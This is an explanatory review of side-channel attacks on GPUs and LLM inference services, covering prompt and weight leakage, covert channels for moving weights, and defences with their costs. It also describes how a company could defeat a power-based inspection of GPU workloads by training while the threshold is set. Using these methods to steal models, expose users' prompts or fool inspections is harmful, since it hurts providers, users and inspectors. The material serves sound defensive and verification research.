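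Zhang and colleagues also found a leak between two virtual machines whose GPUs were joined by an NVLink connection that neither was using. The attacker could use the counters to recognise which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.6%. The researchers set up both virtual machines themselves inside one rented Google Cloud machine, and the attacker may have to install an older driver to read the counters. They didn't try this attack on a neural network, and they left newer generations of NVLink, including NVIDIA's switches, for future work.

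All of these attackers have a GPU in the victim's machine. A company that serves a very large model probably uses whole machines, so the risk is greater on university clusters and clouds that rent out GPUs individually.

### Sharing one GPU

Several customers can also share a single GPU. They can take turns, but the switches between programs leak, as *Leaky DNN* showed. NVIDIA's multi-instance GPU feature (MIG) avoids the switches by dividing the card into partitions. As Nazaraliyev and colleagues found on the GH200, the partitions still share other parts of the machine. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, list several attacks that exploit this:

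| What the customers still share | What the attacker learned |
|---|---|
| Power and temperature sensors for the whole card | Family and settings of a transformer |
| The PCIe link between the GPU and the rest of the computer | Which language model was running |
| Delays caused by memory barriers, which make a program wait for earlier memory operations | Which model was running, the length of its text, and differences between mixture-of-experts prompts of equal length |
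| The CPU's last-level cache, reached through memory that the CPU and GPU share | Which workload was running, with over 99% accuracy |

Most of these attacks identify a model, but Fu and colleagues tried to infer private information about its user. They studied hybrid models, which combine attention with a fixed-size recurrent state. There had been little evidence about leaks from this family beyond predictions. The user's private text changes the state, which the model keeps using when the conversation moves on to public text. If the hybrid also has a mixture of experts, the state influences which experts run, and this changes the card's power draw. On a partitioned A100, an attacker without special privileges could use power readings for the whole card to infer the user's age better than by guessing from the ages in the training data.

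The attacker needed a service that let them add public text to the victim's session and to other sessions with known histories, repeat the same requests many times, and calibrate the readings in the same session. The private texts were synthetic. The result shows that a partitioned card's power draw can carry private information, but it doesn't show that a stranger could profile the users of an ordinary chatbot.

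A partition has only part of one GPU's memory, so it can't run a model that needs several GPUs. Attacks across partitions are therefore a greater threat to small models, including the fine-tuned ones that companies run for themselves, than to the largest commercial models.

### The cost of copying billions of weights

BarraCUDA's search took about six minutes per 16-bit weight on one GPU. For a model with 70 billion weights, that comes to

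$$70 \times 10^9 \times 6 \text{ minutes} = 7 \times 10^9 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

or about 800,000 years on one GPU. At $3 an hour, it would cost $21 billion, roughly 200 times the $100 million often given as a minimum for training GPT-4.

With 8-bit weights, the search would cover 256 possible values instead of the 35,000 or so that BarraCUDA tested. If search time is proportional to the number of candidates, the cost falls to about $150 million. A wealthy state could pay that, so the model's size alone doesn't rule out the theft.

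Collecting enough traces might not be the main difficulty either. BarraCUDA's hardest case needed 20 million traces, and a server that takes 20 milliseconds per decode step runs that many steps in less than five days. Recording them at a billion one-byte samples a second would take about 400 TB of storage. An attacker who got a probe close enough could therefore collect traces from a busy service much faster than in a laboratory.

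But the calculation assumes that the attacker knows the inputs to every layer and can search for one weight at a time. On a shared service, most inputs come from other users. Sums of several products already prevent a one-by-one search on the RTX 4090 and would probably be a further obstacle here. An 80-block model also has about 320 rounds of weight multiplications in sequence, five times as many as Llama 3.2 1B and far more than the 21 layers that made the noise-free attack by Qaiss and colleagues fail.

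Security specialists also doubt that anyone could steal a large model's weights this way. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND, a US research organisation, wrote that leaking the full weights directly through a side channel is "considered by many to be infeasible" because there are so many of them and the channels are slow. The experts RAND interviewed held widely differing views on side-channel attacks. Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University argued in *Spilling the Neural Tea*, an April 2026 post on Computer Architecture Today, the blog of the professional group SIGARCH, that no existing side channel can reliably recover billions of weights.

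Rakin suggests that attackers aim for a copy that behaves like the original. They would use side channels to learn rough facts about the weights, such as their signs, how many are zero and how many bits each one uses, and then train the copy. But this assumes that the attacker has some of the original training data, which he says may be unrealistic.

RAND considers a side-channel attack more plausible against the key that decrypts the weights, or gives access to them, than against the weights themselves. A 256-bit key is about 4 billion times smaller than 70 billion 16-bit weights, and side-channel researchers have decades of experience attacking keys. RAND cites an attack that used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room. An attacker would still have to obtain the encrypted weights.

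A slow channel is less of an obstacle if the attacker already has a program that can read the weights. The program can deliberately transmit them through a *covert channel*, using the same delays that a side-channel attacker would observe. Dutta and colleagues sent 3.95 MB a second from one GPU to another through the cache, enough to move a 140 GB model in about ten hours. The best covert channel that Zhang and colleagues built over NVLink carried about 71,000 bits a second and would need six months to move the same model. Neither channel helps an attacker who can't read the weights, and both only move data between GPUs in the same machine.

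RAND includes this threat in its security levels. Level 4, which is meant to stop most routine operations by leading state hackers, calls for protection against the simplest attacks on emissions. Level 5, for the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, calls for advanced measures against side channels. RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve Level 5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn that level into detailed requirements.

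The slowness of side channels does much less to protect a model's design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's approach to the methods and know-how behind AI systems, and found 44 ways to attack them. It focuses mainly on people, because a few lines of code or a short conversation can give away some of these secrets. By the same logic, a slow signal could be enough to reveal an architecture described by a few dozen numbers.

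### Checking what a GPU runs

The signals that help an attacker could also help an inspector. An agreement to limit AI training would need a way to check that a company's GPUs are doing only the work it has declared, such as answering users' questions, and aren't secretly training a new model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether an inspector could do this by measuring the current flowing into a GPU.

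Kimpson clamped a current probe around a power cable of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity at about 200,000 samples a second. The GPU ran a decoder-only transformer with 168 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. The declared work was prefill, decode and idle time. Kimpson also ran training, both openly and disguised in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference on spare capacity, varying its timing, padding it with other work, and lowering the GPU's power limit.

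A classifier trained on examples of cheating may miss a new kind of cheating, so Kimpson trained a model only on recordings of the declared work. The model scores each five-second window of current, giving higher scores to windows that are less like those recordings. Kimpson set a threshold that 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work exceeded. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

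This check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with each kind of disguised training. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 training episodes, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, that were hidden between stretches of inference, typically after 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but most of that time was idle and only about half an hour was decode, so the true rate during decode could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

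The margin was also small. The threshold was 0.629, and the training run hardest to tell from declared work never scored below 0.658, but a few windows of declared work reached 0.68.

The check depends on having complete recordings of the declared work. Kimpson tested what happens if an inspector leaves some of it out:

| Training examples | Recordings used to set the threshold | Hidden training episodes | False alarms |
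|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill and idle | Decode and idle | All 188 caught | One in 8.8 hours |
| Decode only | Decode only | 164 of 188 began with an alarm already on | During 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode only | Decode and idle | All 188 missed | None |

The failure in the second row is obvious because the alarm sounds almost constantly when the GPU is idle. The failure in the third row is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. Idle time looks very different from decode, so it scores high and pushes the threshold up to 0.786, above the scores of training. The check then misses training, but it appears to work perfectly because it never raises a false alarm.

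A company could cause the same kind of failure on purpose by training while the inspector makes the recordings that set the threshold. The threshold is the level that 5% of the recorded windows exceed, so adding 18 windows of training to the original 340, just over 5% of the total, raises it to the level of the training scores. The check then misses the best-hidden training entirely. It still flags more than 99% of ordinary, undisguised training, so testing it with that kind wouldn't expose the problem.

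Real training runs use thousands of GPUs, and Kimpson didn't test one probe on several GPUs at once. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes checking what goes in and out of a whole cluster instead. *ShadowScope* (2025), which uses side-channel signals to check that a GPU computes correctly, warns that earlier methods that compare a signal with a reference are fragile and very sensitive to interference.

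### What an eavesdropper could learn

An inspector has advantages that an eavesdropper rarely gets, including a probe on the power cable, knowledge of the model and days of recordings from the same chip. If the inspector can't tell two activities apart, an eavesdropper with the same sensor and less information probably can't either. For example, Kimpson's check could not distinguish a training run that kept its updates from one that discarded them.

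The inspector's successes are harder to repeat on new workloads or on other days. Kimpson also trained a classifier on other workloads recorded with the same GPU and probe. It detected only 0.6% of the best-hidden training and mistook every window of prefill for training. Reference recordings also became less reliable over time. One made from a few minutes of decode wrongly flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of decode from other days. An eavesdropper who practises on a different chip with different software would probably do worse.

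The eavesdropper's task is easier in one respect, though, because a company that suspects nothing has no reason to disguise its work. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used supply current to tell training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy, on model families their classifier had never seen. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training with 98.2% accuracy from GPU telemetry alone, across nine GPU models. Their accuracy fell as low as 43% against companies that tried to hide training. Someone with access to a data centre's power readings could therefore plausibly learn when a company is training a model and when it is serving one, which could be valuable to a competitor.

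Faster sensors might reveal more than these measurements did. At 200,000 samples a second, a chip running at 1.5 GHz completes about 7,500 clock cycles between samples, so the signal from any single multiplication is lost. The probes in the weight-recovery experiments record much faster, but they have to be much closer to the chip than a building's power meter.

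## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A defence usually removes one signal and leaves the others. Several defences stop the attack they target with modest overhead, but researchers have measured that overhead on language models mainly for defences against software-based attacks. None of the studies discussed here tested masking or shielding on a transformer.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves | Measured cost |
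|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off telemetry | Reading a neighbour's power and temperature | Probes, antennas and delays on shared hardware | None measured |
| Equal work for every expert | Counting the tokens each expert received | Leaks outside the experts | 1.38 to 2.71 times the work, on a DNA model |
| Hiding table addresses | Reading prompts from table lookups | Prompt length | 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, and slower replies to short prompts |
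| A prefix cache for each customer | Detecting or guessing other customers' prompts | Packet sizes and speculative decoding | 44–46% longer wait for the first token, on one model |
| Masking | CPA against weights | Architecture | Up to 5.9 times the chip area, on small networks |
| Shielding and jamming | Radio measurement from a distance | Attacks by software | None measured |
| Confidential computing | Reading memory and links directly | Timing, power and memory addresses | 4–8% on an H100 |

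### Withholding power and temperature readings

The Energon attack and the attack by Fu and colleagues on hybrid models both rely on telemetry, so neither works without it. NVIDIA, in its reply to Chaudhuri and colleagues, recommended disabling telemetry for confidential computing and for cards divided with MIG. It said it was still evaluating how much telemetry it could safely expose.

Chaudhuri and colleagues propose a narrower restriction, in which only administrators can read the sensors. Customers would see utilisation and memory use. When the card ran hot or drew a lot of power, they would get a warning and perhaps a slight slowdown. The researchers didn't test this. Customers might be able to infer from a slowdown that a neighbour was working the card hard, and they could work out a model's approximate size from memory use if the figure covered the whole card.

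Another proposed defence uses software to hide the model's architecture. The owner would make several smaller versions of the model that do the same job, and the service would choose one at random for each run. An attacker who recognised any of these versions would still learn an architecture that works, so this defence may protect less than it seems to.

Restricting telemetry does nothing against a probe, an antenna or a program that times its own memory reads. The attack by Ding and colleagues on a mixture-of-experts model took its token counts for prompts from NVIDIA's profiling tool, so disabling the detailed performance counters, as Nuriyev and Kulp recommend, should stop that part. But the attack identified the experts behind each word of the answer by timing memory reads, which an operator can't switch off.

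### Giving every expert the same work

A mixture-of-experts model leaks text because different tokens use different experts. If every expert ran for every token, and the software discarded the results it didn't need, an attacker would see the same activity whatever the text. DeepSeek-V2 Lite normally runs 6 of its 64 experts in each layer, so the expert computation would grow by a factor of

$$\frac{64}{6} \approx 10.7$$

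The rest of the computation would stay the same, so the whole model would need about six times as many multiplications per token (a rough estimate from the sizes of its experts).

Padding adds less overhead when many tokens are processed together. *CipherGenome* runs the experts of a DNA model on encrypted data, but still reveals to the program that distributes the work how many tokens each expert receives. *Layer-max padding* adds dummy tokens until every expert in a layer has as many as the busiest one. If four experts receive 3, 0, 2 and 1 tokens, each processes 3, and an observer learns only that the maximum was 3. For stretches of 1,024 tokens, this increased the number of tokens sent by a factor of 1.38. The accuracy of the classifier that identified the DNA's source fell from 54.9% to 8.9%, close to guessing. A stricter version, *oblivious padding*, closed the channel completely at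 2.71 times the cost.

These figures wouldn't apply to a language model writing an answer for one user. In decode there is only one new token, so the busiest expert receives one token and layer-max padding makes every expert process one. That is the full 10.7-fold cost. A server that handles 64 users together has 384 pieces of expert work per layer, or six per expert on average. If the busiest expert received 12, padding would only double the work. (This is an inference from the method, and actual routing may be less even.)

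Nuriyev and Kulp suggest measures with less overhead, such as adding noise to the router's scores or periodically renumbering the experts. They leave measuring the overhead to future work. The noise can make the answers worse, and an attacker might work out a new numbering from how often each expert runs.

Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off between security and answer quality for sparse attention, a method that reads only the most relevant earlier tokens. They replaced between 10% and 30% of the selected tokens with random ones and tested the models on questions about finance. Replacing more tokens made the attack less successful but the answers worse. With 30% replaced, Llama 3 8B's score on ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, fell from 0.48 to 0.16, a loss that a service would probably not accept.

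### Hiding which row the software reads

The simplest way to hide an embedding lookup is to read the whole table every time and keep one row. The table in Llama 3.2 1B is about 525 MB, so a full scan would add roughly a fifth to the 2.5 GB of weights that each decode step already reads. Scanning the table separately for each token of a 1,000-token prompt would mean reading 525 GB.

*Oblivious RAM* (ORAM) achieves the same secrecy with fewer reads. It keeps the data shuffled, reads several blocks for each one it needs, and moves the data around so that repeated lookups don't go to the same place. *LAORAM* (2021), a study of the embedding tables in recommendation systems, reports that the overhead of Path ORAM, a common version, is proportional to the logarithm of the table's size. With four rows in each group, a lookup in a table of 128,256 rows would read about 64 rows.

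*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the *tokenizer*, the software that turns a prompt into token numbers. The tokenizer usually runs on the CPU, even when a GPU does everything else. It splits each word into characters and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs, using a table of allowed merges. For the word "BPE" with a space before it, the software looks up the pairs space–B, B–P and P–E. If the next lookups include a pair that starts with " B", the space and the B have merged. Each pair has a fixed address, so an attacker who sees the addresses can replay the merges and recover the text. An earlier attack, TDXRay, reconstructed prompts this way with over 90% similarity, although Intel's TDX technology encrypted all of the victim's memory.

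Protecting the tokenizer with a standard ORAM made it 19.3 times slower and tripled the average wait for the first token. Lee and colleagues reduced these delays. Because the tokenizer's tables never change, their software can keep several shuffled copies of them. After a copy has served a limited number of lookups, the software reshuffles it in the background while other copies take over. The GPU also starts processing the beginning of the prompt while the CPU is still tokenizing the rest.

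The defence was tested on four models with 4 to 12 billion weights, running on an NVIDIA H100. For prompts of 2,000 words, three of the models took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long to produce the first token as without protection, but the wait was still only about 260 milliseconds. For those three models, the delay disappeared at 100,000 words. The smallest model remained 1.4 to 1.9 times slower on long prompts, because its prefill finished too quickly to hide the time spent reshuffling. The defence used 1.2 to 2.4 GB of extra memory. Protecting the conversion of output tokens back into text changed the time per token by less than 1%, and should also weaken the attack by Weiss and colleagues, which relies on observing that conversion.

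The length of the prompt still leaks. Lee and colleagues calculated that if the prompt were one of 20,000 conversations known to an observer, its length alone would narrow the candidates to roughly 46 on average, and to about two for prompts longer than 500 bytes. Real users can write far more than 20,000 different prompts, so length would rarely identify one outside such a test.

This defence doesn't cover the embedding lookup, which comes after the tokenizer. An operator can protect the lookup by moving it to a separate GPU, but this isn't enough on computers where the CPU and GPU share a cache.

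### Giving each customer a separate prefix cache

A server can close the prefix-caching leak by reusing a prompt's keys and values only for the customer who sent it. *Governing the KV Cache* does this by adding a *salt*, a secret value tied to the customer's account, to the calculation of each cache entry's label. Two customers who send the same text then get different labels, so neither can find the other's entry. The study also reports that a variant, boundary salting, can preserve reuse between customers.

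*Mirage* compared several defences on a server running SGLang. One of its test attacks used the method of Song and colleagues to find a hidden word among 467 candidates. The results for a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights were:

| Defence | Hidden words found | Wait for the first token on public prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | Baseline |
| Separate cache for each customer | 0.5% | 44–46% longer |
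| Salted labels | 0% | 44–46% longer |
| Sharing only prompts judged harmless | 0.5% | About the same |
| Delaying replies to suspicious requests | 0.2% | Within 1.5% |

Separate caches also reduce the number of requests a server can handle, because the GPU has to repeat work. With Llama 3 8B, a server with separate caches reached its limit at around 14 requests a second, while one with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many.

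These losses come from a test in which many customers sent prompts that could share cache entries. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that a customer with a separate cache can still reuse their own earlier prompts, as happens throughout a long conversation. A service whose customers have little text in common should therefore lose much less than 44%.

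Sharing only harmless prompts keeps most of the benefit of sharing, but depends on a classifier to identify sensitive prompts. If it mislabels a private prompt as harmless, that prompt is exposed. On a smaller model with 1.8 billion weights, the attack still found 2% of the hidden words, compared with 6.2% without the defence.

*Mirage*'s own defence keeps the cache shared but hides the time the cache saves. The server counts how many different continuations people have tried after the same sensitive beginning, and it allows one at full speed. After that, it delays the whole stream of words so that a cached reply takes as long to arrive as an uncached one. A normal request for sensitive text took about 150 milliseconds to produce its first token, and the same request during an attack took 418.

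*Mirage* works against an attacker who guesses a prompt token by token, since that takes many guesses. It should work less well against one who already has a complete document and wants to know whether someone else has submitted it, because that takes a single guess. It also doesn't hide the counts of cached tokens that some services report, which Sun and colleagues used. Separate caches stop both attacks. A malicious customer could use *Mirage*'s delays to slow down honest users of a shared document, but only to the speed they would have had without the cache.

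None of these measures affects speculative decoding or packet sizes, for which services have tried padding and grouping tokens.

### Masking the arithmetic

CPA works because an attacker who guesses a weight can predict the numbers in the chip's registers. *Masking* makes those numbers random. *MaskedNet* (2019) splits each input into two *shares*, a random number and the input minus that number. The chip processes the shares separately and combines them only when it is safe.

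Suppose the input is 5, the secret weight is 3, and the chip keeps only remainders after division by 17. If the random share is 9, the other must be 13, because 9 + 13 = 22 leaves a remainder of 5. Multiplying each share by 3 gives 27 and 39, which leave remainders of 10 and 5. These add up to 15, the correct product. An attacker who knows the input and guesses the weight correctly will predict 15, but neither share has that value. In the next run, the random share might be 2, and the chip would hold 6 and 9 instead.

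This works for a linear layer because multiplication by the weights can be done on each share separately:

$$W(x_1 + x_2) = Wx_1 + Wx_2$$

It takes about twice the work. Other parts of a transformer are harder to split:

- Attention scores multiply a query by a key, and both need shares. The product $(q_1+q_2)(k_1+k_2)$ has four parts, two of which mix the shares of the query with those of the key.
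- Softmax takes exponentials, and $e^{s_1+s_2}$ equals $e^{s_1} \times e^{s_2}$. The shares now have to be multiplied instead of added, but the next step is to add the exponentials of many tokens.
- Softmax and normalisation both divide by a number calculated from the data, and division doesn't split. For example, 1/(2+3) is 0.2, while 1/2 + 1/3 is about 0.83.

Masking only the linear layers would leave the attention scores exposed. Those scores depend on the secret query and key weights, so an attacker could try to work backwards from them. Floating-point numbers add another difficulty, because rounding interferes with the exact cancellation that the method needs. (These points follow from the arithmetic.)

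The tests so far used much simpler networks than transformers. According to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), an attack that broke an unprotected network with 200 traces still failed after 100,000 against *MaskedNet*, a binary network running on an FPGA. *BoMaNet* (2020) extended masking to every part of such a network. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) reports a fully masked network that withstood tests with 2 million traces, but leaves softmax and other operations to future designs.

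Full masking slowed the network by 3.5% but needed 5.9 times the chip area, according to *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023). If an AI accelerator's multiplication units grew by the same factor, about a sixth as many would fit on a chip of the same size. Another masked design used 64% more area and 5.5 times the energy. No one can add this kind of protection to a GPU already in use.

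### Shuffling, noise and changing weights

Shuffling randomises the order of the multiplications. If a product can appear at any of eight moments, an attacker who watches one moment sees it in only an eighth of the traces. The correlation falls to about an eighth, and the attack needs about 64 times as many traces. In the ideal case, where every moment is equally noisy, an attacker who adds up all eight moments needs only about eight times as many. Adding noise also helps, since doubling its strength roughly quadruples the number of traces needed.

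Neither method hides everything. Shuffling the multiplications doesn't change how long an activation function takes, so an attacker may still recognise the function from its timing. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure* addresses this by varying the timing of activation functions. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) reports that this took 2.8% to 11% more time for a layer of 4,096 neurons, but the tests ran on a simple microcontroller.

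Shuffling also assumes that the chip does its multiplications one after another. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) argue in *No TPU Left Behind* that this rules it out on GPUs and TPUs, which do many at once. Their alternative needs no hardware changes and works on the Edge TPU, the chip they had attacked with TPUXtract. They train several interchangeable versions of each layer's weights and randomly choose one version of each layer for every run. Three versions of each of ten layers give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

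The Edge TPU can't choose between alternatives with an ordinary "if" instruction, so for convolutional layers the program computes every version of the layer in random order, multiplies the chosen one by 1 and the others by 0, and adds the results. The model's size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions.

When the versions differed enough, the signal fell below the usual detection threshold for most of a network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. The tests included layers of EfficientNet, which *BarraCUDA* had attacked. These tests only show that the signal was undetectable with the number of traces recorded. The extra computation also doesn't hide the architecture. For a language model with 70 billion weights, two versions at 16 bits each would need 280 GB instead of 140 GB, and the developer would have to train both.

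Some defences fail when researchers look for weaknesses in them. *Double Strike* (2026) breaks countermeasures for neural networks that rely on approximation.

Defences for chips that run language models on local devices have been proposed but little tested. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) describes how a small reconfigurable area on the chip could provide masking, noise, shuffling and memory traffic of constant shape. Alhalawani and colleagues, who recovered text from a Raspberry Pi's radio emission, leave low-cost defences to future research.

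### Shielding, distance and jamming

Researchers told NVIDIA about the radio-leakage attack in *BarraCUDA* in September 2023. Two months later, the company rated the problem as low severity and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. This advice suits a guarded data centre, but not a camera or car computer that the attacker has bought. *BarraCUDA* suggests shielding, noise, shuffling and masking, but someone who owns the device can remove the shield.

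Shielding should work better against an attacker in the next room. In the far field, doubling the distance halves the signal strength, so an attacker facing the same background noise needs about four times as many traces. A metal case that cuts the signal to a tenth would increase the number a hundredfold. These are estimates from general physics, and none of the studies discussed here measured a shielded GPU. Signals can also leave a shielded case along its power cables unless the cables have filters.

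Distance alone is an unreliable defence. The ModelSpy attack by Xiao and colleagues worked from up to 6 metres away with an ordinary antenna, and from more than 10 metres in an early test with a dish-shaped one. NVIDIA's GPUs already vary their clock frequency slightly to reduce radio interference, but this didn't hide the signal.

Xiao and colleagues propose two countermeasures. The first is to jam the GPU's signal with radio noise. A Wi-Fi access point near the equipment made ModelSpy less accurate, but the GPU's signal spans 5 to 6 GHz, so jamming it could also disrupt Wi-Fi. The second is to run dummy models on the same GPU to mask the real model's activity. Xiao and colleagues warn that this could slow the real model considerably and cost companies money. They didn't test this method, but they cite earlier work in which it reduced radio leakage.

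### What confidential computing covers

Confidential computing runs the model inside trusted execution environments, which are meant to keep out even the machine's owner. Intel's TDX encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine, and NVIDIA's version extends the protection to the GPU. A signed report called an *attestation* lets the customer check that the protection is on. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after that check succeeds.

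*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 GPU encrypts its link to the CPU but not its main memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs, and that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes the NVLink traffic as encrypted. Encrypting NVLink should stop an attacker who taps the link from reading the data passing between GPUs, but it doesn't necessarily hide the amount or timing of the traffic, which an attacker would use to count a model's blocks.

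The overhead is small compared with that of the other defences. *When Agents Handle Secrets* reports a slowdown of 4% to 8% for the H100 under particular workloads. Most of the benchmarks used models with 1 to 70 billion weights, so the overhead for much larger models is less certain.

Encryption doesn't hide when the chip is working, how much power it draws or which addresses it reads. TDXRay recovered prompts from addresses alone. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found a smaller leak in NVIDIA's system. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the processor that manages the GPU, and compared how long transfers of 8 to 4,096 bytes took. The times could reveal a transfer's size but not its contents. The researchers recommend making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

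The owner of the machine is also a stronger attacker than another customer. Lee and colleagues note that the owner controls the machine's software and can use its performance counters and power measurements. The owner can also run one program at a time, which removes much of the noise that makes attacks on shared machines difficult. Disabling telemetry, as NVIDIA advises for confidential computing, removes the easiest way to take these measurements, but an owner can still clamp a current probe around the power cable, as Kimpson did.

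Confidential computing doesn't separate customers of the same service from each other, either. If they share a prefix cache, the timing leak remains, so the service also needs separate caches or delayed replies inside the protected machine.
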